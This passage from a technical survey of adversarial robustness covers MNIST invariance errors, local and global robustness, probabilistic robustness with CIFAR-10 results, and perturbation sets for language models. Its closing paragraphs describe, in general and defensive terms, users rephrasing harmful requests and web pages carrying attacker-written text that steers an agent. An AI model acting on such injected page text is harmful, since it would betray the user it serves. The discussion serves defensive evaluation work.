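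Even MNIST networks trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations with radii below 0.1 agreed with people less often on the altered digits than an ordinary network did. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to patterns that are reliable only within the dataset. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in MNIST and is hard for an attacker to change, but it does not make a digit an 8. Training on rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem but did not remove it. MNIST's neat, centred digits may make such patterns unusually reliable, so the size of the effect on other datasets is uncertain.

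### Local and global robustness

Robust accuracy also measures robustness only around the inputs tested. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, call a classifier locally robust at an input if its label stays the same within a distance ε of that input. Global robustness requires this at every possible input. In one of their examples, a classifier of single numbers is trained on 0, 0.3 and 0.4 in one class and 0.7 and 1 in the other, and it switches class at about 0.695. For ε = 0.1, it is locally robust at every training point except 0.7, which is only about 0.005 from the switch point. It is not globally robust for any ε above zero, because numbers just below and just above the switch point receive different labels.

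Every useful image classifier also changes its label somewhere on the gradual path from a cat picture to a dog picture. Izza and Marques-Silva consider both definitions problematic and efforts to certify robustness futile. Their objection is strong against promises of robustness at every possible input, but a certificate can be useful without such a promise. Certified accuracy on a test set still indicates how often proofs will succeed on similar images, though not on photographs taken with a new camera or in fog.

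Mangal and colleagues also describe handling unfamiliar inputs by running the verifier on each one as it arrives and declining to answer if the proof fails. Suppose an attacker has moved an original image by at most ε, and the verifier proves that every image within ε of the altered one gets the same label. The original is one of those images, so the attack has not changed the label. As with randomized smoothing, an attacker can still try to force the system to decline. The guarantee also doesn't cover a file that someone wrote from scratch, because no original exists.

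### Allowing a small share of errors

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, keep the norm ball but drop the demand for correctness at every point of it. They choose a distribution r over the perturbation set, such as the uniform distribution over the ball, and a tolerance ρ. An input x with correct label y passes if

P( f(x + δ) ≠ y ) ≤ ρ, with δ drawn from r.

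With a tolerance of ρ = 0.01, an input passes if the network is right on at least 99% of its perturbations. The share of inputs that pass is the probabilistic accuracy. It is never lower than robust accuracy, because an input with no errors passes at any tolerance. As ρ falls to zero, the requirement approaches the worst-case standard, but it still allows errors on a set of perturbations with zero volume.

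For every input, the earlier network A fails on one of 100 equally likely changes, so its average accuracy is 99% and its robust accuracy is 0%. Its probabilistic accuracy is 100% at ρ = 0.01 and 0% at any smaller ρ. The probabilistic requirement is therefore between the other two in strictness, but probabilistic accuracy can be higher than both other accuracies, as it is here at ρ = 0.01.

Robey and colleagues also train networks for this standard. Their program draws random perturbations of each image and lowers the average loss over the worst fraction ρ of them. These are their CIFAR-10 results for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255:

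| Training | Clean | Average over random changes | Right on 90% of changes | Right on 99% of changes | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 91.31% | 86.35% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Adversarial | 84.38% | 84.15% | 83.18% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| Probabilistic | 93.82% | 93.77% | 91.45% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

Probabilistic training gives the best results under random changes to the input and barely reduces clean accuracy, but like ordinary training, it is useless against an attacker.

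Both findings arise because, in high dimensions, random changes affect a classifier much less than chosen changes of the same size. For a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 images and an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, an image must be about 0.02 from the decision boundary to be classified correctly under 99% of perturbations, about 0.04 for all but one in a million, and 0.5 for all of them.

Robey and colleagues prove that, for two normally distributed classes, the loss in accuracy from requiring probabilistic robustness at any fixed tolerance above zero shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of input values. At zero tolerance, the loss does not vanish as d grows. They present this as an escape from the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. But the trade-off disappears only for random perturbations, and it does so because the requirement becomes hardly stricter than clean accuracy.

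### A camera in fog and a malware filter

A vehicle's camera has to recognise obstacles in rain and fog. Nobody chooses the fog to cause an error, so the operator mainly needs the camera to be accurate in the weather where the vehicle is used. A probabilistic requirement is a useful addition because it applies to each obstacle separately. If a network misses one rare type of obstacle in half of all fog conditions, its average accuracy may still be high, but it fails the requirement for that obstacle when errors are allowed in at most 1% of conditions (ρ = 0.01).

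The acceptable error rate should depend on how often the camera is used. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each process ten images a second for two hours a day handles 72 million images daily. An error rate of one in a million would mean 72 errors a day, and confirming with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that takes about three million random trials without an error. Optimised fog, like that in ImageNet-UA, can reveal weaknesses sooner than random trials, but it would be a mistake to reject an otherwise good camera because it fails on a fog pattern that never forms.

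A malware filter needs to be judged by its worst case over all programs that still do their damage, because malware authors do not choose their programs at random. Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that a malware author would make only small changes to a randomly chosen sample. Catching every damaging program is not a realistic goal, so a more useful measure is how much work it takes to evade the filter. Gilmer and colleagues note that an imperfect filter can be worthwhile if it relies on features that are hard for attackers to change. A defender who can retrain the filter after each new attack has an easier task than one whose filter has to withstand all future attacks unchanged.

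Many systems face both accidents and attackers. In a separate view included in the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, co-author Goodfellow recommends choosing a network according to how often attackers are likely to be present. Of the CIFAR-10 networks in the last table, the adversarially trained one makes fewer errors overall than the ordinary one only if attacks make up more than about 18% of inputs. If an error under attack does 50 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the adversarially trained network does less harm overall once attacks exceed about 0.4% of inputs. The choice depends at least as much on how much harm a successful attack does as on how common attacks are.

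### Perturbation sets for language models

Text consists of discrete symbols, so it has no equivalent of making a pixel slightly brighter. The number of edits to a text is a poor measure of how much its meaning has changed. Changing one letter turns "the drug is now approved" into "the drug is not approved", while a faithful paraphrase may share hardly any words with the original. Tramèr and colleagues' argument about distances also applies to text, because a measure that always ranked texts correctly by meaning would already solve much of the task.

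One option is to allow only substitutions from a fixed list of synonyms. The number of possible versions of a sentence is then finite, and a tester can sometimes check them all. A sentence of 20 words with four synonyms for each has 3,121 versions with at most two substitutions, but about 95 trillion with any number of them. A complete check proves robustness for that list only, and the list may be wrong. "Bright" can replace "light" in "a light room" but not in "a light meal".

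Another option, used in the 2026 verification competition, is to convert sentences into vectors and verify a region around each vector, but a counterexample in that region may not correspond to any real sentence. Model size is also an obstacle. Mangal and colleagues favour certificates based on a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast a network's output can change. The standard attention layers in large language models have no such bound, but Mangal and colleagues suggest that modified transformers with one could eventually provide some guarantees.

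Sampled paraphrases, like those that Rabanser and colleagues used for agents in 2026, are a good way to estimate reliability for ordinary users. Each paraphrase has to keep the original meaning, which another language model can check cheaply. Its occasional mistakes have little effect on an average, but they matter far more in a search for the worst case, because the search will tend to select texts that the judging model wrongly accepts as equivalent.

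For security, similarity to an original text is often the wrong criterion. A person who wants harmful help from a model can phrase the request in any way that still conveys it. This person corresponds to the payload attackers described by Gilmer and colleagues. If an agent reads web pages, an attacker may control all the text on one page but none of the user's instructions. The perturbation set should contain everything the attacker could write on that page, and the requirement should state what the agent must still do or never do.

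Such a set is far too large to check exhaustively, and no small ball contains it. Evaluators therefore rely on attacks. Like many image defences, defences for language models that looked strong on fixed tests have failed against attackers who adapted to them. Some guarantees do not depend on the model. Mangal and colleagues point out that developers usually deploy a model as one component of a larger system. If separate software blocks an agent from making payments, and works correctly, no web page can cause the agent to make one.
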